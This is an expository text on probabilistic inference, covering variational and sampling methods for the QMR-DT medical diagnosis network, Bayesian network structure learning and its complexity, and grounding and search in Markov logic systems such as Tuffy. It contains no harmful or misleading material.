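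Faster computers have since raised the limit. At a trillion multiplications a second, with one multiplication per disease in each term, a case with 36 positive findings would take about 40 seconds, and one with 61 would take about 39 years.

Rounding causes another problem. Quickscore adds and subtracts numbers close to 1 to get a result that may be extremely small. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so if the findings have a joint probability of 10⁻²⁰, the rounding errors are larger than the answer. Jaakkola and Jordan began to have this problem with 16 positive findings.

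### The variational method

Jaakkola and Jordan's solution was to make some positive findings behave like negative ones. We can write the probability that a finding is absent as e⁻ˣ, where x is a sum with one term for the leak and one for each disease present. The term for disease j is θⱼ = −log(1 − qⱼ). The probability that the finding is present is then 1 − e⁻ˣ, and its logarithm is a curve in x that bends downwards throughout. Any tangent to such a curve lies on or above it. A tangent with slope ξ gives the upper bound

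P(finding present | diseases) ≤ exp(ξx − f*(ξ)), where f*(ξ) = (ξ + 1) log(ξ + 1) − ξ log ξ.

Because x is a sum, the exponential is a constant times one factor per disease. The finding therefore no longer makes the diseases dependent on each other or doubles the number of terms. In the graph, this is equivalent to deleting the finding and adjusting the priors of its possible causes. The slope ξ is the "variational parameter", and the method picks the value that minimizes the upper bound on the probability of all the findings.

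In the example with two diseases, we can treat finding 1 exactly and replace finding 2 with its bound. The best slope is about 0.62, which gives a constant of 0.34 and factors of 1.54 for disease 1 and 1.76 for disease 2.

| Diseases present | Probability of finding 2 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.34 |
| Disease 1 only | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Disease 2 only | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.92 |

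The poor bound in the first row does not affect the result here, because finding 1 cannot occur in a patient with neither disease. The upper bound on the probability of both findings is 0.0818, and the exact value is 0.0782. The altered model gives disease 1 a posterior of 0.603 instead of 0.585 and leaves disease 2 at 0.591. The errors are small, but they wrongly rank disease 1 above disease 2.

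For a full case, Jaakkola and Jordan had to choose which positive findings to treat exactly. They first approximated all of them, then restored each one separately and recorded how much the bound changed. The findings that changed it most were treated exactly. They began with every positive finding approximated because measuring the error from approximating a single finding in the original network would have required the exact answer. With 12 findings treated exactly, Quickscore adds only 4,096 terms, however many other positive findings there are.

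They also derived a lower bound of the same form. Together, the two bounds give an interval guaranteed to contain the posterior probability of a disease. The posteriors from the altered model have no such guarantee.

### The comparison with sampling

The main alternative was likelihood-weighted sampling, which Shwe and Cooper had adapted to QMR-DT. It samples only the diseases and weights each sampled combination by the probability of the observed findings given those diseases. It then estimates a disease's probability as the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations containing that disease. Sampling the findings as well, and discarding samples that contradict the evidence, would leave almost no samples in a case with dozens of positive findings.

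This still works badly if diseases are sampled from their priors, because most sampled patients are nearly healthy and get tiny weights. Shwe and Cooper therefore sampled likely diseases more often, adjusted the weights to compensate, and updated the sampling probabilities as they obtained new estimates. For every disease, they also split each sample's weight between "present" and "absent" in proportion to the probability of each given the rest of the sample.

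They tried this on two conference cases with 51 and 50 positive findings. No exact answer was available, so they compared shorter runs with 64-hour runs of the same algorithm. For the first patient, whose final diagnosis listed five diseases, the long run gave thrombophlebitis of the legs a probability of 0.99 and mitral stenosis 0.80. But secondary pulmonary hypertension, also in the diagnosis, had a probability of 0.00066 and ranked 211th, while primary pulmonary hypertension ranked first. Mitral stenosis can cause the secondary form. Better inference would not fix this error, because QMR-DT has no arrows between diseases, so evidence of mitral stenosis could not make secondary pulmonary hypertension more likely.

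Jaakkola and Jordan first compared the methods on the four conference cases with 20 or fewer positive findings, which Quickscore could solve exactly in 26.9 seconds on average. The variational method took 0.11 seconds with up to eight findings treated exactly and 0.85 seconds with up to 12. To measure accuracy, they counted how far down the approximate ranking a physician would have to read to find all of the 20 truly most probable diseases. With eight exact findings, the physician would have to read 23 places. Ignoring the remaining findings instead of approximating them raised that number to more than 50. Even with 6.15 seconds per case, sampling was clearly less accurate than the variational method with 12 exact findings.

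The other 44 cases had no exact answers to compare with. Two sampling runs of 400,000 samples each often disagreed. Jaakkola and Jordan noticed that many of the sampler's estimates for the probability of the findings lay outside the variational bounds and so had to be wrong. They kept the 24 of the 48 cases in which both runs fell approximately within the bounds. The two runs largely agreed on these cases, and their estimates served as the reference.

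| Method, on the 24 selected cases | Time per case | Places needed to cover the 20 likeliest diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Variational, 12 findings treated exactly | 0.29 seconds | 30 |
| Likelihood-weighted sampling, average of ten runs | 8.83 seconds | 70 |

The variational method was more accurate in a thirtieth of the time. However, the cases had been selected partly using its own bounds, and its accuracy on the other 24 is unknown. The guaranteed intervals were less useful. Across all 48 cases, about a third of the intervals were tight and nearly half were too wide to be of any use. Jaakkola and Jordan attributed the wide intervals mainly to Quickscore's rounding errors.

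### Forty thousand conditions

In 2016 a team at the Chinese internet company Baidu set out to build a much larger network of the same type, for a messaging service where people could describe their symptoms and get a diagnosis. They planned to cover about 40,000 diseases and health conditions, roughly the number in the International Classification of Diseases (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2016, *Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks*).

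The network they had finished was smaller and covered the care of mothers and infants, with 665 diseases, 1,276 symptoms and 10,552 arrows. To test speed at full size, they generated an artificial network with 40,000 diseases, 12,000 findings and 384 million arrows. Because it had no medical content, they could use it to time the algorithms but not to check whether a diagnosis was right.

Adding diseases increases Quickscore's work much less than adding positive findings does. Going from 534 diseases to 40,000 multiplies the work by 75, while going from eight positive findings to 36 multiplies it by 268 million. The test queries on the mother-and-infant network averaged eight positive findings, so an exact answer needed about 256 terms. Xie and colleagues were worried about the total computation needed to serve millions of people a day.

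Jaakkola and Jordan's method processes the exact findings first and then fits the slopes ξ to the result, so it has to fit them again for every patient. Xie and colleagues reduced this computation by processing the approximated findings first. Each slope then depends only on the disease priors, so a server can compute it once and reuse it.

The researchers were also concerned about errors in the priors. Acne affects most teenagers, while some syndromes affect fewer than one person in ten million, and even experts can misjudge such rates by a factor of ten. Exact inference does not correct these errors. When the researchers deliberately scrambled the priors, their approximation sometimes did better than exact Quickscore at picking the diagnosis that medical experts had assigned to a query.

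Specifying a real network of this size would itself be a large task. At QMR-DT's average of 76 findings per disease, 40,000 conditions would need about three million arrows, each with a probability. Xie and colleagues nevertheless preferred a Bayesian network to a system that learns only from data, because a Bayesian network's conclusions are easier to trace and because experts can describe the symptoms of diseases too rare to provide a large set of examples. Caroli disease, a malformation of the bile ducts, has fewer than 250 recorded cases worldwide.

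### Training a neural network to answer the queries

All these methods start afresh, or nearly so, with each patient. Amortised inference does most of the work in advance. A team at Babylon, a digital health company in London, trained a neural network to estimate the answers to a Bayesian network's queries. Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, describe the procedure:

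1. Draw a complete imaginary patient from the Bayesian network, sampling each event after its parents.
2. Pick a random fraction between 0 and 1, and hide each event with that probability.
3. Give the neural network the visible events and train it to predict all of them.
4. Repeat with new patients.

The training penalises confident wrong predictions so that the best possible output is the true conditional probability of each event. Hiding a different set of events each time prepares the neural network for any combination of evidence. The Bayesian network can generate unlimited examples, so training doesn't require data from real patients. After training, the neural network estimates the probability of every event in one pass.

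Douglas and colleagues checked the estimates against reference probabilities from 300 million samples. The best neural network had a mean error of 0.0052, but the largest error in each test case averaged 0.295. Despite the low mean error, the estimate for at least one event was seriously wrong in a typical case.

To correct such errors, they used the neural network to guide sampling. Drawing each event independently from its estimated probability would give poor results when events are correlated. If two events always occurred together, each with probability 0.001, independent draws would produce the pair once in a million samples, and that sample would then get 1,000 times the normal weight and distort every estimate. Drawing the events in sequence and running the neural network again after each draw is accurate but slow. Douglas and colleagues tested a faster mixture, a quarter from the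 neural network's estimates and three quarters from the Bayesian network's own tables. After 250,000 samples, its results had a correlation of more than 95 per cent with the reference, compared with 92 per cent after two million samples without the neural network.

Inference is still hard in general with this method. A mathematical theorem guarantees that some neural network can approximate all the answers. *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (2018) notes that the network must have enough hidden units, but the theorem sets no limit on how many. The trained weights act like the hint for each input size in the stronger form of P ≠ NP from the previous section. If that form is true, then for some Bayesian networks the required size of the neural network must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of events.

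### Diagnosis with language models

Recent work on automated diagnosis has largely moved to language models, which have no explicit table of diseases and findings. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that uses a language model to simulate a panel of clinical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. In QMR-DT, the corresponding step would be a new conditional query after each finding.

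The researchers tested it on simulated cases, including 304 difficult ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| Emergency department | 80% | 47% (one figure for physicians) | |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a version also meant to limit the cost of tests got 81 per cent of the difficult cases right. The physicians were generalists working alone, but specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. Dmytro Syzov's *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Difficult Cases* (2026, in Ukrainian) attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying language models and a further gain to the simulated panel. The best results used OpenAI's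 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Simulated cases cannot show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes an earlier study, published in April 2026 by researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School.

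The Microsoft comparison did not test MAI-DxO against a Bayesian network, so it gives no evidence about which would diagnose better. It also scored the final diagnosis, while QMR-DT is meant to give a probability for every disease. A system can name the right disease in most cases even if its probabilities for the other diseases are inaccurate or inconsistent with one another.

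## Learning the network: how many graphs have to be searched

The arrows in QMR-DT came from physicians' knowledge of which diseases cause which findings. When no expert can supply the arrows, an algorithm has to infer them from records of which events occurred together, a task called structure learning.

Two events allow three graphs, because there can be no arrow between them or one arrow in either direction. OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists 25 graphs for three events, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would take about 130 years to check all the graphs for ten events.

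MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph* gives a formula for the number aₙ of graphs on n events, starting from a₀ = 1:

aₙ = the sum over k from 1 to n of (−1)ᵏ⁻¹ × C(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × aₙ₋ₖ.

Every acyclic graph has at least one event without parents. We can choose k such events in C(n, k) ways. Each may or may not have an arrow to each of the other n − k events, which can form any acyclic graph among themselves. The alternating signs correct for counting the same graph more than once. For three events, the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

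Some of these graphs cannot be distinguished using data alone. With two events, an arrow from A to B can represent the same joint distributions as an arrow from B to A. A chain of 50 variables has 50 equivalent versions, one for each variable that could come first. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) reports a test of a leading algorithm on such chains. The algorithm found the links, but the directions it gave were only guesses. Many algorithms therefore look for a class of equivalent graphs.

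### Scoring a graph

One common approach gives each graph a score and searches for the best one. A widely used score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald (2025), in *Embracing Discrete Search*, define as

BIC = k ln(N) − 2 ln(L).

Here N is the number of records, k is the number of probabilities in the model, and L is the highest probability the graph can give to the data. Lower scores are better. An extra arrow cannot worsen the fit, but it adds probabilities to the model, so it lowers the score only if the fit improves enough.

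Suppose A is true in half of the records, and B is true in 60 per cent of the records where A is true and 40 per cent of the rest. The table shows B's part of the score.

| Records | B has no parent | A is B's parent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 143.2 | 143.8 |
| 200 | 282.6 | 279.8 |

The graph without the arrow has the better score with 100 records, but adding the arrow improves the score when there are 200 records in the same proportions.

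The score splits into one term per event because a Bayesian network's joint distribution is a product of one factor per event. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and k is also a sum over events. Each term depends only on one event and its parents, so an algorithm can compute it once and reuse it for every graph in which that event has those parents. If cycles were allowed, we could pick the best parents for each event separately.

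### Exact search by dynamic programming

Silander and Myllymäki (2006), in *A Simple Approach for Finding the Globally Optimal Bayesian Network Structure*, used this property to find a best graph without checking them all. Their method relies on the fact that every acyclic graph has at least one sink, an event with no children. If we remove a sink from a best network, what remains must be a best network for the other events, since otherwise we could improve the whole by replacing that part. The algorithm works as follows:

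1. Compute the score of every event with every possible set of parents.
2. For each event and each set of candidates, find the best parents within that set.
3. For each set of events, from the smallest to the largest, try each event as the sink. Add its best score to the score of the best network for the rest, and keep the best choice.
4. Starting from the full set, remove the best sink repeatedly to get an order of the events, and give each event its best parents among those before it.

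With n events, there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ scores in the first step and 2ⁿ sets in the third. For ten events, that is 5,120 scores and 1,024 sets, compared with 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. But each additional event slightly more than doubles the work. Thirty events need 16 billion scores, and 60 need about 3.5 × 10¹⁹.

Silander and Myllymäki found a best network for 20 variables and 2,310 records in 13 minutes on a laptop, and also solved a problem with 29 variables. Almost 20 years later, Wienöbst and colleagues still put the limit of exact search at roughly 30 variables. For larger problems, local search adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time, but it can stop at a graph that no single change improves even though a better graph exists.

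### When structure learning is NP-hard

Chickering (1996), in *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete*, studied the BDe score, which measures how probable a graph is given the data and prior beliefs. He proved that deciding whether any graph reaches a given score is NP-complete when each event is limited to K parents, for any K of two or more.

The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether removing at most a given number of arrows from a directed graph can break all its cycles. Chickering turned each arrow into a group of five extra variables. A group scores highest when its links form a path in the direction of the original arrow. Since a Bayesian network cannot contain cycles, some groups must deviate from this arrangement, and each deviation multiplies the score by at most 24/25. A network with a high enough score therefore exists exactly when removing no more than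 the allowed number of arrows can break all the cycles.

The data in this proof consist of a single record, and the problem is hard because of an elaborate set of prior beliefs. This left open whether learning becomes easy with plenty of data. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks Is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Heckerman and Meek, 2004) showed that in general it does not. In this version of the problem, the algorithm has access to the true joint distribution and must find the graph that represents it with the fewest probabilities. This is NP-hard even if the algorithm can get immediate answers to any query about independence or probability. It is also NP-hard if each event is limited to k parents, for any k of three or more.

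In this second proof, the distribution comes from a network with hidden variables. The problem is easier if some graph over the recorded variables matches all the independences in the distribution exactly and no event in that graph has more than a known number of parents. Chickering and colleagues point out that an existing algorithm then finds the graph with a polynomial number of independence tests.

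*Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) extends this kind of result to data with hidden variables. If each of N variables has at most k links, the method needs on the order of N²⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ tests in the worst case. This does not contradict the hardness proof, because the method looks for a causal model rather than the smallest Bayesian network. The bound is polynomial in N for a fixed k, but it can still be too large to be practical. With 100 variables and at most three links each, it is 10²⁰ tests.

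Researchers disagree about how much the hardness results matter. Chickering and colleagues thought the conditions that make the problem easy were unlikely to hold in most real situations. Wienöbst and colleagues object that people cite the hardness results to dismiss search over graphs even where those results do not apply. Simulated benchmarks usually avoid the hard case because they record every variable. The hard case would generally arise with hospital records that listed findings but not the diseases behind them.

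### Trees

In 1968, C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu published a fast exact method for learning networks shaped like trees, in which each event has at most one parent. It computes the mutual information of every pair of events, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It then links pairs in order from most to least mutual information, skipping any link that would close a loop. Finally, it picks any event as the root and points all arrows away from it.

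The method finds the tree that gives the data the highest probability. For 1,000 events, it compares 499,500 pairs of events instead of searching all of the about 10²⁹⁹⁴ possible trees. Queries on the learned network also take little computation, because its treewidth is 1.

The method works because each link contributes a fixed amount to the fit, whatever other links the tree contains. This is no longer true when an event can have two parents. Suppose an event is true when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the event, but together they determine it.

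Restricting the search to a narrower class of graphs does not always make it easier. Chickering and colleagues cite Christopher Meek's proof that it is hard to find the best path, a tree in which no event has more than two links. They also cite Sanjoy Dasgupta's proof that it is hard to find the best polytree, a graph that has no loops but allows an event to have several parents.

### NOTEARS: acyclicity as a smooth constraint

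*DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) replaced the search over graphs with a search over matrices of real numbers. Its method, NOTEARS, was designed mainly for continuous measurements. It models each variable as a weighted sum of its parents plus random noise. The entry wᵢⱼ of a matrix W is the weight of the arrow from i to j, and a weight of zero means there is no arrow. NOTEARS searches for a W whose graph has no cycles and which predicts the data with small squared errors and few large weights.

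For d variables, they showed that W has no cycles exactly when

h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0.

W∘W is the matrix W with every weight squared, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the kth power of a matrix of arrow weights, the diagonal entries add up the routes of k arrows that return to their starting point. The exponential combines the routes of all lengths. A graph without cycles has no such routes, so the trace equals d, the sum of the ones on the diagonal of the identity matrix. Squaring the weights prevents positive and negative routes from cancelling out.

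With two variables, a weight of 0.5 in one direction and 0.2 in the other give h ≈ 0.01. Setting either weight to zero gives h = 0. Because h changes smoothly with the weights, a standard optimiser can adjust them all at once while pushing h towards zero. The program is about 50 lines of Python.

NOTEARS does not remove the underlying difficulty, because the optimisation has many local solutions and the method is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes bring no immediate improvement. But on the problems Zheng and colleagues could also solve exactly, its scores were close to the best possible.

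### The objection about variable scale

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) argued that much of the success of NOTEARS and similar methods came from an unintended pattern in simulated data. In a typical simulation, each variable inherits variance from its parents and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. If B depends only on A, least squares scores the arrow from A to B better than the reverse exactly when B has the larger variance. Recording A in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million and can reverse the inferred arrow.

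They measured "varsortability", the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations. They then built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to choose each one's parents from those before it. On graphs of up to 50 variables with 1,000 samples, it matched NOTEARS. When they rescaled all variables to the same variance, both methods did far worse. In a real protein data set, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

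Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, replied that varsortability is not the whole explanation, giving examples in which continuous methods fail despite high varsortability and others in which least squares succeeds despite low varsortability. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) proposes replacing squared error with a likelihood score that does not change when the data are rescaled. Even with such a score, the optimiser may fail to find the best graph. Reisach and colleagues had already found that a continuous method with a likelihood score did badly on rescaled data.

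Wienöbst and colleagues give more direct evidence of a problem with the optimisation. Their algorithm, FLOP, searches over orders of the variables by moving one variable at a time, and restarts from altered versions of the best order so far. FLOP's graphs had lower values than those of DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS, even on the quantity DAGMA is designed to minimise. On random graphs with 50 variables, about 200 arrows and 1,000 samples, FLOP found the correct class of equivalent graphs in 60 per cent of cases, compared with none for DAGMA.

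Better search does not always help. On graphs where a few variables have many links, FLOP with 100 restarts found a graph that scored at least as well as the true one in 94 per cent of cases, but found the correct class in only 10 per cent. With 1,000 samples, the true graph often did not have the best score.

### Ten thousand variables

In *Scalable Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks by Learning Algorithm Ensembles*, Liu, Ou-yang and colleagues (2025) learned networks of about 10,000 variables from 1,000 samples. Their method divides the variables into clusters, runs four versions of a greedy search on each cluster, keeps the graph with the best BIC for each, and merges these graphs. They chose the four versions in a one-time step that took 48 hours.

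The test networks were many copies of a small published network joined by extra arrows. F1 combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network copied | True arrows | F1, ignoring direction | F1, with direction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8,800 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 24 seconds |
| Alarm | 13,713 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 96 seconds |
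| Pigs | 14,978 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 35 minutes |
| Mildew | 14,472 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 6 minutes |

The two best older algorithms produced no answer within 24 hours when run on all the variables together. Liu and colleagues had rescaled the data, so sorting by variance would not have helped. But networks made of loosely connected copies suit a method that works in clusters. In a preliminary test on random graphs of 1,000 variables, NOTEARS reached an F1 of 0.099 in an hour, while the best older algorithm reached 0.71 in about ten minutes.

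*CauScale* (2026) reports a faster approach, a neural network trained in advance on simulated graphs of up to 500 variables. On graphs of 1,000 variables with linear effects, it took 0.83 seconds, compared with three hours for NOTEARS. Its mean average precision was 96.6 per cent, which means it ranked nearly all the true arrows above the false ones.

### Most combinations of parents never occur

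These large tests used continuous variables, and in a linear model an extra parent adds only one coefficient. True-or-false events are harder because a full probability table doubles in size with each parent. Deng and Aragam note in *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) that most earlier continuous-optimization methods for such data assumed that each parent has a separate effect, so they can miss effects that depend on combinations of parents.

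Suppose an event has ten parents, each true 10 per cent of the time and independent of the others. Its table has 1,024 rows, of which 968 have three or more parents true. In 1,000 records, about 70 fall into those 968 rows, so at least nine in ten of those rows have no data.

A search for the best score can still produce such tables. In a hepatitis data set with 20 variables and 155 records, Silander and Myllymäki found that the best network under the BDe score gave one variable 13 parents. Even if each parent had only two values, that variable's table would have 8,192 rows. The best network under BIC gave no variable more than two parents.

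BIC penalises every row, which keeps tables small but also makes it miss real dependence on many parents. With 1,000 records, perfect prediction of a true-or-false event can raise the score by at most 2 × 1,000 × ln 2, or about 1,386. Each additional row lowers the score by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Eight parents add 255 rows and lower it by about 1,761, so the best-scoring graph never gives such an event more than seven parents, even if the event depends on eight. With a million records, the maximum is 16.

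Noisy-OR tables, like those in QMR-DT, need less data because they have only one number per parent, and embeddings avoid both the tables and the search for a graph. Another option is to keep the full table and use a prior that pulls the estimates for different rows towards common values, as in *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (Dombowsky and Dunson, 2025). This helps when counts are small, but the estimate for a combination of parent values that never occurs in the data depends entirely on the prior and the other rows.

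## Citation databases in Markov logic: how rules become millions of clauses

When people already know how events depend on one another, they can write those dependencies as rules instead of learning a graph from data. In Markov logic, a few rules can cover a database of thousands of papers, but a program that applies them may have to handle billions of clauses. *Tuffy* (Niu, Ré and colleagues, 2011) uses an example with five rules for sorting papers by research area.

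| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| A paper belongs to only one category. | 5 |
| If an author wrote two papers and the first is in a category, the second is in it too. | 1 |
| If a paper in a category cites another paper, the other is in that category too. | 2 |
| Every paper has at least one author. | infinite |
| A paper is in the category "Networking". | −1 |

An infinite weight makes a rule hard, so any world that breaks it has probability zero. A negative weight makes a world less probable if the statement is true in it, so the last rule expresses the belief that few papers are about networking. The user also supplies known facts: the authors and citations of every paper, and the categories of some papers. The program has to work out the other categories.

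### Counting the clauses

In logical notation, the shared-author rule is Wrote(x, p₁) ∧ Wrote(x, p₂) ∧ Cat(p₁, c) ⇒ Cat(p₂, c). Grounding replaces its four variables with every combination of an author, two papers and a category. For 500 authors, 1,000 papers and 10 categories, that gives 500 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 5 × 10⁹ clauses. At 20 bytes each, they would fill 100 gigabytes. The citation rule has no author variable, so it gives 1,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 10⁷ clauses.

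A rule with k variables over n individuals has up to nᵏ groundings, so for a fixed rule the number of clauses grows polynomially with n. Doubling the number of individuals multiplies the clauses of a three-variable rule by 8 and of a four-variable rule by 16. The number of worlds grows much faster. With 1,000 papers and 10 categories, there are 10,000 events of the form Cat(p, c), and so about 10³⁰¹⁰ worlds. Doubling the number of papers squares that figure. A large enough computer can therefore store the clauses of many useful networks, but no computer can enumerate all the worlds.

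### Known facts remove most clauses

Most of the five billion clauses are unnecessary. If Joe did not write paper P3, every clause that begins "if Joe wrote P2 and P3" is true whatever the categories are. The program can drop such a clause because it multiplies the weight of every world by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z.

If each author wrote four papers, there are 500 × 4 × 3 = 6,000 ways to choose an author and two different papers by that author. With 10 categories, this gives 60,000 clauses instead of five billion. If each paper cites ten others in the database, 100,000 of the citation rule's ten million clauses remain.

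This pruning relies on rules containing known facts and on most possible facts being false. It removes no clauses from the rule "friends of friends are friends" when all the friendships are unknown. Venugopal (2017), in *Advances in Inference Methods for Markov Logic Networks*, uses this rule to illustrate a network too large for ordinary inference methods.

Lazy grounding further reduces the number of clauses by assuming that most unknown events are false. If neither of two papers is in a category, the citation clause that links them for that category is already true, and the program can leave it out. It creates the clause only when the first paper might enter the category.

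### Alchemy and Tuffy on four data sets

Alchemy, developed at the University of Washington, was the most widely used Markov logic software in 2011. It grounded rules with nested loops, trying one value after another for each variable. Tuffy, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, instead translated each rule into a relational database query. For the shared-author rule, a database can sort the authorship records by author and pair only the papers listed under the same name.

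Niu and colleagues compared the two on a computer with 4 GB of memory. The tasks were to predict which professors advise which students, extract structured records from citations, classify papers, and find citation records that refer to the same paper (entity resolution).

| | Adviser prediction | Information extraction | Paper classification | Entity resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 302 | 2,600 | 51,000 | 510 |
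| Rules | 94 | 1,000 | 15 | 3,800 |
| Unknown events | 4,600 | 340,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Grounding time, Alchemy | 48 s | 13 s | 3,913 s | 23,891 s |
| Grounding time, Tuffy | 6 s | 13 s | 40 s | 106 s |
| Memory, Alchemy | 411 MB | 206 MB | 2.8 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Memory, Tuffy | 9 MB | 8 MB | 19 MB | 184 MB |

The database was faster mostly because of its methods for matching records. When Niu and colleagues forced it to use nested loops, grounding the classification rules took more than ten hours instead of 40 seconds. Alchemy used more memory because it kept all its intermediate results there. For classification, it used 2.8 GB to produce 4.8 MB of clauses.

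The number of individuals doesn't reliably predict how much space the clauses need. Entity resolution had a hundredth as many individuals as classification, but its clauses took up 34 times as much space. On an entity resolution data set twice as large, Alchemy ran out of memory and crashed. Tuffy finished, but needed about 2 GB, 11 times as much as before. If each doubling of the data multiplies the clauses by eight, a computer with 16 times the memory can handle little more than one further doubling.

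### Searching for the most probable world

After grounding, both programs looked for the most probable world. The cost of a world is the total weight of the clauses it violates, ignoring minus signs, and a clause with a negative weight counts as violated when it is true. The most probable world is the one with the lowest cost, and finding it is NP-hard. Both programs used WalkSAT, a search method that works as follows:

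1. Start from a random world.
2. Pick a violated clause at random.
3. Half the time, change the value of a random event in that clause. Otherwise, change the event that lowers the cost most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and remember the best world so far.

WalkSAT cannot confirm that the best world it has found is the best possible, so the practical aim is to make as much progress as possible with each step. Tuffy did this by splitting the problem into independent components. Papers that share no authors or citations, even through a chain of other papers, have no clauses in common, and the classification data had 489 such components.

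Splitting a network into components can make the search much shorter. Suppose there are 1,000 components, each with two events, X and Y, and three clauses: "X" with weight 1, "Y" with weight 1, and "X or Y" with weight −1. The best state for each component has both events true and violates only the third clause, since a clause with negative weight counts as violated when it is true. WalkSAT reaches this state in at most four steps on average for a single component. Searching all 1,000 components separately therefore takes at most 4,000 steps on average.

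Now suppose the program searches all 1,000 components together, and 999 are already in their best state. Each of those 999 still has one violated clause, and the last has two. WalkSAT picks among the 1,001 violated clauses at random, so 999 times out of 1,001 it moves a component out of its best state. Niu and colleagues prove that the average time to get every component right at once grows exponentially with the number of components. Tuffy avoids this problem by recording the best state found for each component separately. It can then combine those states, because the cost of a world is the sum of the costs of its components.

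For information extraction, which had 5,341 components, they calculated that searching the whole network at once would need at least 2²⁰⁰ more steps than searching each component separately. In practice, with ten million steps, searching by component lowered the total weight of violated clauses in the best world found from 1,933 to 1,635 for information extraction and from 1,943 to 1,281 for classification. The exponential gain requires that even the best possible world violates some clauses. If it violates none, WalkSAT leaves each component alone once all its clauses are satisfied.

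### Why splitting failed on entity resolution

The entity resolution data formed a single component, so Niu and colleagues tried to split it. Their method holds one part fixed while WalkSAT searches the other, then switches, and repeats this several times. It works well when few clauses span both parts. On the classification data, a finer split that cut about 420 of 10,000 clauses led to better solutions.

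Entity resolution with 510 individuals produced about two million clauses, and even a split into two parts cut over 1.4 million of them. Tuffy then used less memory but took longer to find good solutions, because the best values in each part depended heavily on the other. Entity resolution naturally produces dense connections because any record might match any other, and a rule such as "if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C" ties every possible match to many others. A better split is also hard to find, since Niu and colleagues prove that finding the best split into equal halves is NP-hard even for a network with one short rule.

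*Scaling Inference for Markov Logic with a Task-Decomposition Approach*, by Niu, Zhang and colleagues, describes Felix, a later system from the same group that instead divides the rules by task and gives each task a specialised algorithm. One such task is matching names that refer to the same person, for which good algorithms already existed. If two tasks share an event, each gets its own copy, and Felix adjusts a penalty for disagreement until the copies agree. Felix also avoids listing every possible match in advance. For one collection of Enron emails, that list would have contained 1.2 × 10¹¹ records.

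The Felix system processed 1.8 million documents, while earlier systems failed on a sample a thousandth of that size. Felix scored 0.80 out of 1 at linking names to Wikipedia entries, and people scored 0.90 on the same task. It scored only 0.34 at extracting relationships between the people and organisations named in the documents.

### Computing probabilities with MC-SAT

WalkSAT returns one complete set of categories and gives no indication of how certain each one is. A marginal or conditional query needs a different method, and Alchemy and Tuffy both used MC-SAT. Poon and Domingos (2006), in *Sound and Efficient Inference with Probabilistic and Deterministic Dependencies*, designed it for networks with hard or nearly hard rules. For rules with positive weights, it works as follows:

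1. Start from a world that satisfies all the hard rules.
2. Go through the clauses that are true in the current world, and keep each one with probability 1 − e⁻ʷ, where w is its weight.
3. Choose the next world uniformly at random from all the worlds that satisfy every clause kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of worlds in which an event is true is the estimate of its probability.

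MC-SAT keeps a true citation clause of weight 2 with probability 0.86, and it always keeps a hard clause. Gibbs sampling, an older method, can get stuck because it changes only one event at a time. If a hard rule forces two events to agree, changing either one alone breaks the rule, so Gibbs sampling never moves from "both true" to "both false", while MC-SAT can change both in one step.

Poon and Domingos proved that the method is sound even with hard rules. *Prune Sampling* (2019) explains that this means the method's sequence of worlds forms a regular and reversible Markov chain. If it runs long enough, such a chain visits each world in proportion to that world's probability.

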